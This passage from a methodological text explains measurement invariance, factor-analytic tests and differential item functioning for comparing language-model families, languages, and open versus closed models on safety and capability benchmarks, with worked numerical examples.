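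The four proprietary families supply 33 models, or 1.2 per parameter. Only 26 of them have responses on every benchmark, which is fewer than the 27 parameters. Even 70 proprietary models would give only 2.6 per parameter. With so few models, the correlations used in the factor analysis are also uncertain. The correlation of 0.52 between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.38 to 0.63 with 134 independent models, and about 0.21 to 0.73 with 33.

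This sample is too small for most comparisons between families. Only Qwen has more than 27 models, while Google has 16 and Meta 11. The standard method fails for Anthropic, which has six models, because six rows of data are too few to estimate the correlations among eight benchmarks separately. Testing refusal strictness alone is more realistic because its four benchmarks need only 12 parameters per group, but Meta's 11 models would still be too few.

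The language design needs fewer AI models but a larger statistical model. Comparing two languages requires 71 parameters. Of these, 54 are for the two sets of scores, nine are for correlations between the factors in one language and those in the other, and eight are for the correlated errors. A sample of 134 AI models would provide 1.9 models per parameter. Dhar and colleagues tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, in 11 languages. A safety study with eight benchmarks in 11 languages would have 88 columns of scores and 1,232 parameters. Researchers would do better to compare two languages at a time or to assume from the start that some parameters are equal.

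When the groups are very unequal in size, the smaller one limits precision, however many models the other has. With 33 closed and 130 open models, the standard error of a difference in averages is 0.195 standard deviations. Ten times as many open models would lower it only to 0.176. With the original 130, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.55 standard deviations, or 11 points on a benchmark whose scores have a standard deviation of 20. Dependence between models would increase the gap needed. A non-significant result from such a study is therefore weak evidence of invariance.

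The larger group also dominates the overall measure of fit. Misfit is weighted roughly by group size, so the same error in the factor model adds about four times as much to the total χ² in the open group as in the closed one. A factor model that fits open models well may therefore show acceptable overall fit even if it fits closed models badly. Analysts should report fit for each group separately and can repeat the test on random subsets of open models the same size as the closed group.

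### How stable the estimates are

An IRT analysis of single prompts is even more demanding, because a two-parameter model of the study's 5,067 prompts has 10,134 item parameters per group. To study the problem, Jiang and colleagues simulated answers under three IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks, so they knew the true values. They compared four estimation methods (marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network) across 18,000 conditions.

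Classical methods could become infeasible with large benchmarks. Methods that could handle them sometimes gave unreliable item estimates and model rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Non-normal abilities are a particular concern for invariance tests because pooling families that differ in their average trait produces a distribution with several clusters, one of the shapes that Jiang and colleagues identify as a departure from human test data.

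In their split-half check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this instability in real safety data. Without priors, the top 25 prompts kept 38 per cent of their discrimination on HarmBench and 28 per cent on AdvBench. With priors, they kept 76 and 68 per cent.

Random halves do not differ systematically, so the whole drop comes from estimation error. It is large partly because the highest estimates are often the ones that chance has inflated the most. An analyst who picked the most discriminating prompts among open models and then checked them among closed models would see a similar drop, and could mistake it for a failure of invariance. Priors reduce this risk but can hide a real difference, because they pull both groups' estimates towards the same values, most strongly in the smaller group. A useful safeguard is to split the models at random many times into groups of the same sizes as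 the real ones, keeping related models together, and check whether the real grouping produces larger differences than the random ones.

Studies of capability benchmarks have found better stability. Dhar and colleagues also refitted their models on separate halves of their sample and found strong agreement within each language. Their method uses priors too, so their results are more fairly compared with the 68 and 76 per cent figures.

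*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that estimates from only 12 models are stable. Leaving out one model at a time gave item difficulties whose average correlation with the originals was at least 0.97 on every mathematics and coding benchmark tested. This check is easy to pass because the two sets of estimates share 11 models. If each item's estimate were an average of 12 random numbers, removing one number would still give a correlation of about 0.96. The result shows that no single model determines the estimates, but a different set of 12 models might give quite different ones.

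### What to fix before looking at results

Researchers could make many of these choices in ways that favour a particular result, so they should record the following before they see any scores:

- the date on which the list of models closes, and the rules for including a model
- the definition of an open model, and the label of every model under that definition
- each model's developer and parent model, and which one to keep when two are duplicates or share a base model
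- the prompts, sampling settings, length limit and judge, which should be the same for every group
- the provider and date of every API query, because one endpoint in the safety study changed its result on 33.6 per cent of TruthfulQA prompts within two months
- how to score empty or blocked replies, and how many unscored replies a model may have before it is out
- the factor model, including any cross-loadings, and a smaller model to use if a group has too few members
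- the anchor benchmarks, with a reason for trusting them that doesn't depend on the scores
- the smallest gap in a loading or intercept that would change a conclusion, and the number of independent models needed to detect it
- the order of the tests, the criteria for rejecting invariance, and the random splits and developer exclusions that will check the result

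## Testing factors, loadings and intercepts across groups

After recording these choices, the analyst can fit the three-factor model to all groups together and, step by step, hold more of its parameters equal across groups. This is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, the standard invariance test for benchmark-level scores. None of the safety studies discussed so far carries out the full sequence. Stewart and colleagues had only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, so they used simpler tests of single HarmBench prompts instead of a multigroup IRT model. They leave open whether parameter estimates and anchors are reliable in such small groups of related models.

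### The sequence of tests

The analyst starts by fitting the three-factor model to each group alone. If it fits one group badly, there is little point in comparing that group's loadings with another's. Poor fit is a real possibility with language models. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian leanings, fitted factor models of eleven human attitude scales to language models' answers. CFI ranged from 0.27 to 0.84 and RMSEA from 0.12 to 0.26, so no scale met the usual standards.

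Dropping groups that the model fits badly limits the conclusion to the groups that remain. In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed a survey from 68 countries and regions. With survey weights, 37 met a lenient standard of fit when tested individually (a CFI of at least 0.90, along with other criteria), and 24 met a stricter one (0.95). A finding of invariance among those 24 would not extend to the other 44.

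The next model, the configural model, covers all groups at once and sets the same loadings to zero in each. With two groups it has 34 degrees of freedom, 17 for each. The averages can't cause any misfit yet, because each group has eight intercepts to match its eight averages.

The metric step holds each of the eight loadings equal across groups, which lets the analyst estimate group B's three factor variances instead of fixing them at one. This adds 8 − 3 = 5 degrees of freedom. The scalar step holds each of the eight intercepts equal across groups and frees group B's three factor means, which adds another 5.

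| Model | Newly equal | Newly free in group B | Parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | – | – | 54 | 34 |
| Metric | 8 loadings | 3 factor variances | 49 | 39 |
| Scalar | 8 intercepts | 3 factor means | 44 | 44 |

Each step adds five degrees of freedom, three from refusal strictness and one each from truthfulness and contextual harm. Every further group adds another five per step. If the analyst also lets TruthfulQA load on refusal strictness, the metric step adds six instead of five.

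When a step fails, the analyst looks for the benchmarks responsible. For each equality constraint, the software reports a modification index, which estimates how far χ² would fall if the analyst removed that constraint alone. The analyst frees the parameter with the largest index, refits the model and repeats this until the fit is acceptable. The resulting model has partial invariance. A benchmark whose loading differs between groups should normally have a free intercept too, because the gap between two lines with different slopes varies along their length.

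This search can easily pick up noise. If eight independent indices each had a 5 per cent chance of looking significant, at least one would do so about a third of the time. *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale* required a theoretical reason as well as a statistical one before freeing an intercept. In a safety study, the analyst should also check the result on models not used in the search.

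For paired data, such as the same models answering in two languages, a single factor model covers all 16 columns, and the equalities apply between two sets of columns instead of two sets of models. The columns have 136 variances and covariances and 16 averages, or 152 values in total. The configural model has 71 parameters, which leaves 81 degrees of freedom, and the metric and scalar steps again add five each.

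Comparing individual models takes two more steps. Once scalar invariance is established, Sočan proposes testing whether omega is equal across groups and then whether the factor means are. He illustrates the need with a resilience questionnaire that met scalar invariance between people with more and less education. The more educated group's mean resilience was 0.34 standard deviations higher, and its omega was lower (0.79 against 0.84). At a total score of 32.8 out of 40, people from both groups had the same expected resilience. Among people with the same score, the more educated had higher expected resilience below that point and lower expected resilience above it.

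### Judging a loss of fit

Adding equalities almost always raises χ². The chi-square difference test shows whether the rise is larger than chance would produce:

rise in χ² = χ² of the stricter model − χ² of the looser model

If the added equalities are true, the looser model is correct, and the sample is large, the rise follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each added equality. With five added equalities, the rise averages 5 and exceeds 11.07 one time in twenty.

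The part of χ² due to real misfit grows in proportion to sample size, so the test rejects invariance over trivial differences when there are thousands of respondents and misses serious differences when there are only a few dozen. Many researchers therefore look at the change in CFI or RMSEA instead.

The χ² test and the change in CFI can disagree. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used a language model to simulate people's questionnaire answers and compared the simulated men with the simulated women. The metric step raised χ² by 36.87 with 19 degrees of freedom, above the 5 per cent limit of 30.14. But CFI fell only from 0.954 to 0.953, and the researchers accepted metric invariance. At the scalar step, χ² rose by 272.61 and CFI fell by 0.021, so both criteria counted against invariance.

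The usual limits are a fall of 0.01 in CFI and a rise of 0.015 in RMSEA. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of young children, applied both but noted that researchers have not agreed on the best indices or cut-offs. Some researchers use stricter limits of 0.005 and 0.010 for small samples, commonly fewer than 300 respondents in total. Meade, Johnson and Braddy (2008), in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that a CFI limit of 0.002 worked well in their simulations. The French study, which had 543 participants, used a CFI limit ten times as large, at 0.02.

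Such limits come from simulations where researchers know whether invariance holds. In *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance*, Chen (2007) ran two simulation studies and recommended cut-offs for loadings, intercepts and error variances. The same violation changed the fit indices less when the groups differed in size. A fixed limit is therefore easier to pass with 33 closed and 130 open models than with two equal groups. In *Examining Appropriacy of CFI and TLI Cutoff Value in Multiple-Group CFA Test*, Khademi, Wells and colleagues (2023) caution that the 0.01 limit may not suit other sample sizes, estimation methods, item types or model complexity. In *Sensitivity of Goodness of Fit Indices to Lack of Measurement Invariance*, Sokolov (2019) ran separate simulations for categorical data from 10 to 50 groups.

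All this work was designed for tests of people, not for groups of a few dozen related language models whose benchmark scores each summarise hundreds of prompts.

A short calculation shows why sample size matters so much. As long as the factor model's χ² stays above its degrees of freedom,

fall in CFI = (rise in χ² − added degrees of freedom) / (baseline χ² − baseline degrees of freedom)

The denominator, the baseline model's excess misfit, also grows with the sample. Suppose it is 5 per language model, a plausible figure for benchmarks that correlate as strongly as those in the refusal group. The table shows how often a step that adds five true equalities would fail by chance.

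| Language models in total | Rise in χ² at a CFI limit of 0.01 | False rejections at 0.01 | False rejections at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 16% | 26% |
| 130 | 11.5 | 4% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 55 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The stricter limit detects more real violations, but with 60 models it would also reject invariance about a quarter of the time when it holds. The actual false rejection rate would probably be higher, because the chi-square approximation is poor in small samples and related models add to the noise.

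RMSEA can be even more erratic. Suppose the configural model fits 100 language models perfectly, with a χ² of 34 on 34 degrees of freedom. If χ² rose by 8 at the metric step, RMSEA would rise from zero to about 0.04, far beyond the 0.015 limit. Chance alone would produce a larger rise in χ² 16 per cent of the time. The psychologist David Kenny and two colleagues argued in 2014 that researchers should not compute fit indices for models with few degrees of freedom, and should look for the source of the misfit instead. That advice would apply to a test of refusal strictness alone, which has two degrees of freedom per group.

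A better option is to derive limits from the study's own design. For their tests of single prompts, Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 datasets without group differences, kept the real group labels, and set the limit from the largest statistic in each dataset. For a factor model, the analyst can simulate data from the fitted scalar model with the real group sizes, fit the metric and scalar models to each simulated dataset, and use the 95th percentile of the change in fit as the limit. This limit depends on how realistic the simulation is, so the simulation should include the dependence between related models.

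### Why truthfulness is hard to test

The single degree of freedom that truthfulness contributes to each step may test nothing. The correlation of 0.52 between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer determines only the product of their loadings, so estimating each loading depends on covariances with other benchmarks. If TruthfulQA had twice the loading of Do-Not-Answer, for example, its covariance with HarmBench would be twice as large. But both covariances also depend on the correlation between truthfulness and refusal strictness, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimate at 0.01, so their ratio is close to zero divided by zero. With 134 independent models, a true correlation of zero would produce estimates between about −0.17 and 0.17, so noise would largely determine the ratio. A clear correlation between truthfulness and contextual harm could make it possible to estimate each loading, but it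 would have to exist in every group.

If truthfulness is unrelated to the other factors, the metric test can't detect a difference in standardised loadings such as 0.72 and 0.72 in group A but 0.60 and 0.87 in group B.

The scalar test can go wrong in a more misleading way. Suppose both loadings are 0.72 in both groups. Group B's models are slightly more truthful, which raises their scores on each benchmark by 0.20 standard deviations. Do-Not-Answer is also easier for them, which adds another 0.15. The observed gaps are then 0.20 on TruthfulQA and 0.35 on Do-Not-Answer, and the test should reveal unequal intercepts. But the factor model can set the loadings to 0.545 and 0.954, which also multiply to 0.52, and put the trait gap at 0.37:

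TruthfulQA: 0.545 × 0.37 = 0.20

Do-Not-Answer: 0.954 × 0.37 = 0.35

The fit is perfect, so the analyst would accept scalar invariance, but the true trait gap is 0.20 / 0.72 = 0.28, about a quarter smaller than the estimate.

One remedy is to assume that the two benchmarks have equal standardised loadings. The scalar test then works as intended, because the two gaps should be the same size. But the metric step no longer tests anything about truthfulness, and the data can't confirm the assumption. A third truthfulness benchmark would be better. Splitting TruthfulQA in half would provide a third set of scores, but the halves would share a scoring method and a style of question, so the factor would partly measure those.

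Paired data help with the metric step. If the loadings have the same ratio in English and French, the covariance between English TruthfulQA and French Do-Not-Answer should equal the covariance between French TruthfulQA and English Do-Not-Answer. The analyst can test this without knowing the ratio. The scalar problem remains, because the factor model can still fit the gaps in the averages by adjusting the ratio.

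Contextual harm is easier to test because its correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness lets the analyst estimate its two loadings separately, provided the correlation holds in each group. Even so, if AdvBench and Health-ORSC show different gaps, the analyst can't tell from the scores which benchmark behaves differently. The number of indicators also matters in survey research. *Chapter 7 Further Reading*, an online guide to invariance testing, cites a large simulation by Pokropek, Davidov and Schmidt (2019) in which the number of items per scale mattered at least as much as the testing procedure.

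### Choosing the anchor

Having more benchmarks doesn't remove the need for an anchor. For example, four benchmarks of refusal strictness might each have a loading of 10 points in both groups, while group B's averages are higher by 2, 2, 2 and 12 points.

The plain average of these gaps is 4.5 points, or 0.45 units of the trait. The scalar model gives the same estimate if all four benchmarks have equally large errors. But it fits badly, because a trait gap of 0.45 predicts the same 4.5-point lead on every benchmark. Freeing the fourth intercept reduces the estimated trait gap to 0.2. Using the fourth benchmark as the anchor and freeing the other three intercepts gives 1.2 instead.

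| | Group B's lead | Unexplained if the trait gap is 0.45 | Unexplained if it is 0.2 | Unexplained if it is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 2 | −2.5 | 0 | −10 |
| Benchmark 2 | 2 | −2.5 | 0 | −10 |
| Benchmark 3 | 2 | −2.5 | 0 | −10 |
| Benchmark 4 | 12 | 7.5 | 10 | 0 |

The last two solutions reproduce the averages exactly once intercept gaps account for the unexplained points. The fourth benchmark is 10 points easier for group B in one solution, while the first three are 10 points harder for group B in the other. Searching by modification index would lead to the first solution, because freeing the fourth intercept removes all the misfit and freeing any other removes only about a ninth.

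The three exceptions could have a single cause, so needing only one exception is not enough reason to prefer 0.2. If the same automated judge scored benchmarks 1 to 3 and marked group B's replies too harshly, one shared shift of 10 points would explain all three exceptions, and both solutions would be equally simple.

This could happen in the real suite. Three of the four refusal benchmarks (HarmBench, AHB and OR-Bench-Hard) use an LLM judge. Suppose these judges too often mistake one developer's style for a refusal. The developer's models would gain points on HarmBench and AHB, which reward refusing, and lose points on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering. Models that were actually stricter would show the same pattern. Only SORRY-Bench, which has a separately fine-tuned judge, would not fit the pattern, so the search would wrongly free its intercept.

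Researchers could look for outside evidence for an anchor by having people rescore a sample of replies from both groups, or by rewording benchmark 4's prompts to see whether group B keeps its 12-point lead. They could also add a fifth benchmark with new prompts and a different scoring method. If group B led by about 2 points on it, that would support a trait gap of 0.2, while a lead of about 12 points would support a gap of 1.2. Without such evidence, they should report both estimates.

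### Small groups

A non-significant test in a small sample is not evidence of invariance. In the example, suppose the trait has a standard deviation of one unit and each benchmark's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. With 15 independent models per group, a chi-square test of the four intercepts would detect the 10-point discrepancy only about half the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 30 models per group.

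A confidence interval is more informative. If the first three benchmarks are the anchors, the 95 per cent interval for the gap between groups in the fourth benchmark's intercept extends about 8 points either side of the estimate with 15 models per group, and about 4.5 points with 50. If a gap of 5 points would change the conclusion, the smaller study could never rule one out, but the larger study could if its estimate were close to zero. To claim invariance, the analyst should show that the whole interval lies within the range of gaps too small to matter.

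Permutation tests avoid the chi-square approximation. The analyst shuffles the group labels among the models many times, refits the factor models each time, and checks whether the real labels produce a larger loss of fit than most of the shuffled ones. The method assumes that models are interchangeable if invariance holds, which is strictly true only if the groups also have the same distribution of traits, so a large trait gap can distort the result. Related models should be shuffled together. In a comparison of open and closed models, the analyst can shuffle whole developers, but this isn't possible when comparing OpenAI with Anthropic because each group is one developer. When each model is tested in two languages, the analyst can instead swap the language labels at random within each model. Permutation doesn't increase power, and the factor model still has to be estimable in each shuffled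 group.

Factor congruence is simpler. It compares the loadings of one factor in two groups:

congruence = sum of (loading in A × loading in B) / √(sum of squared loadings in A × sum of squared loadings in B)

The congruence coefficient equals 1 when the loadings in one group are proportional to those in the other, and researchers conventionally treat values above 0.95 as showing the same factor. It requires only the estimated loadings and assumes they are reasonably accurate. But it can miss large differences. If the loadings are 10, 10, 10 and 10 in group A and 10, 10, 10 and 5 in group B, the coefficient is 0.97 even though one loading is half as large in group B. It also ignores intercepts, so it can't support a comparison of average scores.

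Bayesian approximate invariance replaces exact equality with a prior belief that differences in loadings and intercepts are small. For example, a prior with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 puts about 95 per cent of differences within 0.2 of zero. This works well when there are many small differences that roughly cancel out, but badly when there is one large difference. With the same prior on all four intercepts in the example, the estimated trait gap would be close to the plain average of 0.45, because that value minimises the sum of the squared discrepancies. In small groups, the result may also reflect the prior more than the data, so the analyst should repeat the analysis with wider priors. If the estimated differences grow as the prior widens, the first result came largely from the prior.

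### Many groups

As the number of groups grows, exact equality becomes less likely and exceptions become harder to find. Comparing 11 languages adds 50 degrees of freedom at each step, and testing them in pairs would take 55 comparisons.

The alignment method was made for this situation. It starts from the configural model and chooses each group's factor means and variances so that as few loadings and intercepts as possible differ substantially. To do so, it minimises a total penalty, in which each difference counts roughly as its square root. One large difference therefore costs less than several medium ones. In the anchor example, the penalties are:

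- trait gap of 0.2: √10 = 3.2
- trait gap of 0.45: 3 × √2.5 + √7.5 = 7.5
- trait gap of 1.2: 3 × √10 = 9.5

Alignment would estimate the trait gap as 0.2 even if it were really 1.2. It assumes that most parameters are nearly equal across groups and a minority differ clearly, so it can't reveal a bias shared by most benchmarks. If a factor has only two benchmarks, alignment may not be able to separate two estimates. For example, if both loadings are 10 points and the groups' scores differ by 2 and 12 points, trait gaps of 0.2 and 1.2 both have a penalty of √10.

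Yang and Ma's survey shows how the alignment method performs on real data. It measured four aspects of trust in scientists with 12 questions, answered by 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. Metric invariance held across the countries and regions, but scalar invariance failed and a partial invariance model did not converge. Alignment gave usable solutions for benevolence and openness, but not for the other two aspects.

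The ranking by aligned scores correlated at 0.971 with the original ranking, but 62 of the 68 places moved, by up to 15 ranks. Most of this movement came from dropping two of the four aspects. When Yang and Ma compared aligned and unaligned scores for the two remaining aspects, the correlation was 0.995 and the median change was one rank. The negative link that the original survey found between trust and populist attitudes towards science also disappeared with the aligned scores. The unaligned two-aspect scores gave a similar result, so the choice of aspects again mattered more than the alignment.

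Language model studies are much smaller than the survey, which had about 1,000 people per country. Dhar and colleagues had 102 models, all answering in every language. Standard alignment also assumes that groups are independent samples, which is false when the same models appear in each group. To compare languages, researchers would need a version of alignment that includes the covariances between languages, or they could compare a few languages at a time with the paired model.

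## Finding items that behave differently across model families, and comparing open with closed models

A multigroup factor model can show that a benchmark works differently for two model families, but not which prompts are responsible. To find those prompts, analysts test individual prompts (items) for differential item functioning (DIF) by checking whether models from different families with the same trait level pass an item equally often.

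Take an item with a discrimination of 1.5 in both families and a difficulty of 0 in family A but 1 in family B. At trait level 0, the IRT model gives these chances of passing:

family A: 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5 × (0 − 0))) = 50 per cent

family B: 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5 × (0 − 1))) = 18 per cent

One unit higher, the chances are 82 and 50 per cent, and two units higher they are 95 and 82. The gap in percentage points shrinks as the chances approach 100 per cent, but the gap in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) is 1.5 at every trait level. Analysts therefore usually measure DIF in log-odds or as an odds ratio, which here is exp(1.5), about 4.5. If the discriminations also differ, the gap changes with the trait level and can reverse. This is called non-uniform DIF and corresponds to unequal loadings in a factor model.

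### Testing a single item

The Mantel-Haenszel test is the simplest method. The analyst sorts models into bands by their estimated trait level and compares the families only within each band. Here is an invented result for 30 models per family:

| Trait band | Family A passes | Family B passes | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6.0 |
| Middle | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3.5 |
| High | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3.9 |

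The test combines the bands into one odds ratio:

common odds ratio = sum of (A passes × B fails / models in band) / sum of (A fails × B passes / models in band)

The bands are the same size, so this is (36 + 42 + 27) / (6 + 12 + 7) = 4.2. Educational testing conventionally counts an odds ratio above about 1.9 (or below its inverse, 0.53) as large DIF if it is also statistically clear. But with only 60 models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.2 to 15, so the true effect could be negligible or very large.

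Wide bands match models only roughly. If family A's models have trait levels 0.3 units higher than family B's within the same band, an item with a discrimination of 1.5 will show a spurious gap of 0.45 in log-odds. Logistic regression avoids this by using the estimated trait level itself:

log-odds of passing = item easiness + discrimination × trait + group effect

The group effect is the DIF. Adding a trait-by-group interaction term tests for non-uniform DIF. In small samples, a ridge penalty helps by pulling the group effects towards zero. Stewart and colleagues screened HarmBench mainly with the Mantel-Haenszel test, using three bands, and checked the results with a ridge-penalised regression.

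Both methods assume that the groups can be matched. This assumption is disputed for comparisons between languages. Dhar and colleagues consider such matching ill-defined because the language itself changes models' overall performance.

Testing many items produces false alarms. At the 5 per cent level, about 20 of HarmBench's 398 prompts would look significant even if none had DIF. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 per cent but makes real DIF harder to detect. With pass rates like those in the table, a study would need about 120 independent models per family to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an item with a true odds ratio of 4.5. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict, since it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. Simulated cut-offs like the one Stewart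 and colleagues used also control the overall error rate, and account for the real group sizes.

Comparing many groups requires more tests. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, proposes a penalty applied to all of an item's group effects together. In the dissertation's simulations, this penalty recovered small effects in particular subgroups that the ordinary lasso penalty missed.

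The number of flagged items says little about how much a leaderboard score is biased. For that, the analyst adds up the effects on the score scale:

score bias at a trait level = average over all items of (chance of passing in A − chance of passing in B)

If 10 items in a 100-item benchmark behave like the example, family A gains 3.2 percentage points at trait level 0. If five of them instead favour A and five favour B by the same amount, the bias is zero, although all 10 have large DIF.

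### Purifying the anchors

The estimated trait level comes from the same items that may have DIF. Suppose a benchmark has ten equally informative items, and four of them are easier for family B by 1 unit of log-odds at the same trait level. Matching models on all ten items overstates family B's trait level by about 0.4. The six fair items then look 0.4 harder for B, and the other four look 0.6 easier instead of 1.

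Anchor purification tries to correct this. The analyst removes the items with the largest DIF, re-estimates the trait from the remaining items (the anchors), and tests every item again, including the removed ones. The analyst repeats these steps until the set of anchors stops changing or for a fixed number of rounds. In the example, removing the four items brings the DIF estimates to 0 for the fair items and 1 for the others.

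Purification fails if most items favour the same family because, like the search by modification index, it relies on most items being fair. If six of the ten items are easier for B, those six look 0.4 easier and the four fair items look 0.6 harder. The fair items then have the largest apparent DIF, so the analyst removes them, and B's advantage becomes part of the estimated trait.

### When a second trait looks like DIF

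The omitted-trait bias that Meredith described can look like DIF in a single item. Suppose a prompt asks for the text of a copyrighted song, and passing it depends on both general strictness and caution about copyright:

log-odds of passing = 1.5 × strictness + 1.5 × copyright caution

Families A and B have the same strictness, but B's models are one unit less cautious about copyright. At a strictness of 0, models in family A (with a copyright caution of 0) pass 50 per cent of the time and models in family B pass 18 per cent. These are the same figures as in the first example, but here the prompt works identically in both families. An analyst who matches models only on strictness can't distinguish the two cases. Matching on both traits removes the gap in this example.

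Stewart and colleagues found this pattern when they compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. When they matched models on one overall refusal score, a few HarmBench prompts showed DIF. Most no longer did when they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright requests, or on seven kinds of harm. This fits their finding that one dimension is too few for HarmBench.

They caution that it doesn't rule out real differences between the developers in particular domains. Matching on a copyright score removes any difference that all the copyright prompts share. If one developer trained its models to be especially careful about song lyrics, this would appear as a higher trait level in the separate matching. That may be the right interpretation, but then a single HarmBench score hides a difference that users may care about. Either way, the overall score doesn't measure one trait on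 which the two developers can be compared.

### Family differences in five capability benchmarks

The largest study of DIF between model families so far concerns capability, not safety. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) asked whether the order of two models with almost equal scores depends on items that favour one family. They used existing answers from 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark, drawn from five open-weight families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral (with Mixtral) and Phi. The benchmarks were MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), and two common-sense tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

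Most of these models are versions that other people had modified and uploaded. Zheng and Yang assigned families by the model's name and kept at most five models per uploader and family. They then divided the uploaders into two halves. They used one half to find the items with DIF and the other to test what happened to the ranking, then swapped the halves, so no model's ranking depended on items chosen with its own uploader's data. Models in the two halves are still related, because different uploaders may have modified the same Llama model.

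The adjustment for ability allowed for many traits. Without using the family labels, Zheng and Yang extracted the main patterns in which models passed which items, and chose the number of patterns by how well they predicted the answers of models from owners left out of the fitting. They needed 8 patterns for WinoGrande and 128 for MMLU and BBH. They then fitted

log-odds of passing = contribution of the patterns + item easiness + item-by-family effect

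The family effects for each item add up to zero, and a ridge penalty keeps them small. An item's DIF is the difference between the effects for the most and least favoured families.

Over three rounds of purification, they kept the half of the items with the least DIF within each subject and level of easiness. They reweighted the items so that every subject and level counted as much as before. For example, if 20 of 40 easy law questions were kept, each counted double.

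Dropping any half of a test reorders models with close scores, so Zheng and Yang compared the reduced test with 1,000 random subsets that had the same numbers of items from each subject and level. They counted how often the order reversed in pairs of models from different owners and families whose full-test scores were within one percentage point of each other. The last column shows how much more often the order reversed than with random subsets when they repeated the analysis with a second estimator.

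| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed with low-DIF items | Reversed with random items | Excess (points) | Excess, second estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 | 23.1 |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 | 12.0 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 | 2.7 |

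In the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random subsets reversed as many pairs as the low-DIF items did. On MMLU-Pro, the reversal rate of 47.1 per cent is close to the 50 per cent expected if the original and new orders were unrelated.

The overall rankings changed little. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.900 and 0.948, and only 2.5 to 4.2 per cent of all cross-family pairs reversed. But the effect extended beyond near ties in the four benchmarks. Among pairs up to five points apart, the low-DIF items reversed 7 to 24 per cent, while random items reversed 2 to 6 per cent.

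WinoGrande showed no excess. It has only 1,267 items, so one percentage point is about 13 questions, and even a random half of the items reversed a third of the near-tied pairs. The second estimator gave a small excess, which could easily be chance (p = 0.087).

That second estimator fitted a multidimensional IRT model directly instead of using the approximation. It confirmed the excess in the other four benchmarks but cut it by more than half for BBH and MMLU, so it is clearer that the effect exists than how large it is. Zheng and Yang also caution that neither method is sure to remove every difference in ability, and any difference that remained would look like DIF.

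Family differences explain only part of the excess. In the four benchmarks, pairs from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often with low-DIF items than with random ones, so items that separate families evidently also separate models within a family. The excess was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger for cross-family pairs, and this difference is the better estimate of what family differences contribute.

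Other checks made little difference. When Zheng and Yang also matched the random subsets on discrimination, the excess was still 14.2 to 24.0 points. It remained significant on all four benchmarks when they left out each family in turn, kept only one model per owner and family, or excluded models whose names suggested merging or distillation.

The item-by-family effects also replicated. Zheng and Yang estimated them separately in the two halves and found median correlations of 0.31 to 0.59. Of the fifth of items with the most DIF in one half, 32 to 39 per cent were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. For 44 to 73 per cent of these shared items, the same family was most favoured in both halves. WinoGrande's effects replicated as well as those of the other benchmarks, so it does have items that favour particular families. These effects apparently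 don't add up to reorder models more than a random subset of items would, as in the example of five items favouring each side.

No model family scored higher on the low-DIF half than on the full test for every benchmark. Gemma models, for example, scored 2.0 points higher on MMLU but 0.5 points lower on HellaSwag. On this evidence, no single correction to a family's scores would work across benchmarks.

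Zheng and Yang also looked for an explanation in the content of the questions. They paired 250 items that had high DIF in both halves with control items from the same subject and level. Two language models then labelled all the items for ten yes-or-no features, without being told which items had high DIF. None of the features met Zheng and Yang's criteria. The largest difference was in questions about space or time, which were 9.6 percentage points less common among the high-DIF items according to one model's labels, but the difference was only 0.8 points according to the other's. Zheng and Yang did not check the labels against human experts, and the features were broad, so a narrower explanation is still possible.

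Zheng and Yang say that the low-DIF half doesn't define a better measure or justify removing items. If one family really is better at a kind of legal reasoning, removing the questions that show this makes the test worse. Their result supports the narrower conclusion that a lead of less than a point between two families may depend on which questions happen to be in the benchmark.

It is unknown whether this applies to safety benchmarks. Refusals depend heavily on each developer's later training, so model family could affect results on single prompts more than it does in a knowledge test. But safety scores often differ by tens of points, and the effects found here would usually be too small to reverse a lead of that size.

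### Answer habits as a hidden trait

One kind of second trait has little to do with the subject of a question. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 BBH items. Their method, the latent space item response model, gives every model and every item a position on a two-dimensional map:

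log-odds of passing = model's overall level + item easiness − distance between model and item

Two items lie close together when the same models do unexpectedly well on both. The method doesn't use the content of the items, so the researchers looked afterwards at what neighbouring items had in common.

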